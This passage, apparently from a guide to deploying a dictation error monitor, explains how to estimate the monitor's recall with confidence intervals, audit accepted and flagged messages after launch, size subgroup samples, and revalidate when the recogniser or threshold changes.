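A monitor that catches all 30 mistakes in a sample may still miss almost one in ten overall. If it catches 27 of the 30, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 73% to 98%.

The calculation also assumes that the known mistakes are a random sample of all mistakes. If the team collected its 30 examples from flagged outputs, the monitor catches all of them by definition. User complaints are a better source, but users mostly report mistakes that are easy to notice.

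### A programme of checks after launch

A team that runs the dictation monitor could store each message's original transcript, predicted error and threshold, along with the versions of both models and a few facts about the recording. Each week, it could have people grade a random sample of accepted messages to measure missed mistakes and a sample of flagged messages to measure false alarms. A second person should grade a smaller sample of both kinds, because a few grading errors could outnumber the real mistakes among accepted messages.

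Results for subgroups need larger samples than an overall audit provides. Suppose 5% of the accepted messages come from speakers with a particular accent. After 20 weeks, the auditors will have checked about 1,000 of these messages. Even if they found no missed mistakes, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, almost three times the overall rate of about 0.1%. The team can audit more messages from this group and give each one less weight in the overall figures. If it reports 20 subgroups, though, about one of the 95% intervals will miss the true rate by chance. The team should therefore check an alarming result on a new sample from that group before drawing a conclusion.

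Any change to the recogniser, the error model, the threshold or the source of the messages calls for a new validation. Before switching to a new recogniser, the team should run it on recordings with known text, recompute the errors and score the error model again. Audits from before the switch shouldn't count towards the new system's results. If an outside company supplies the recogniser and may update it without notice, the team can run a fixed set of recordings every day and look for changes in the transcripts.

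The test recordings become less reliable with reuse, because each decision based on them tunes the system to them slightly. Newly audited messages can replace them, as long as nobody has used those messages for training. The team should also decide in advance how it will respond to bad results. For example, it might lower the threshold if the interval for missed mistakes lies entirely above 0.2% of accepted messages, and send every message to a person if it lies above 1%.
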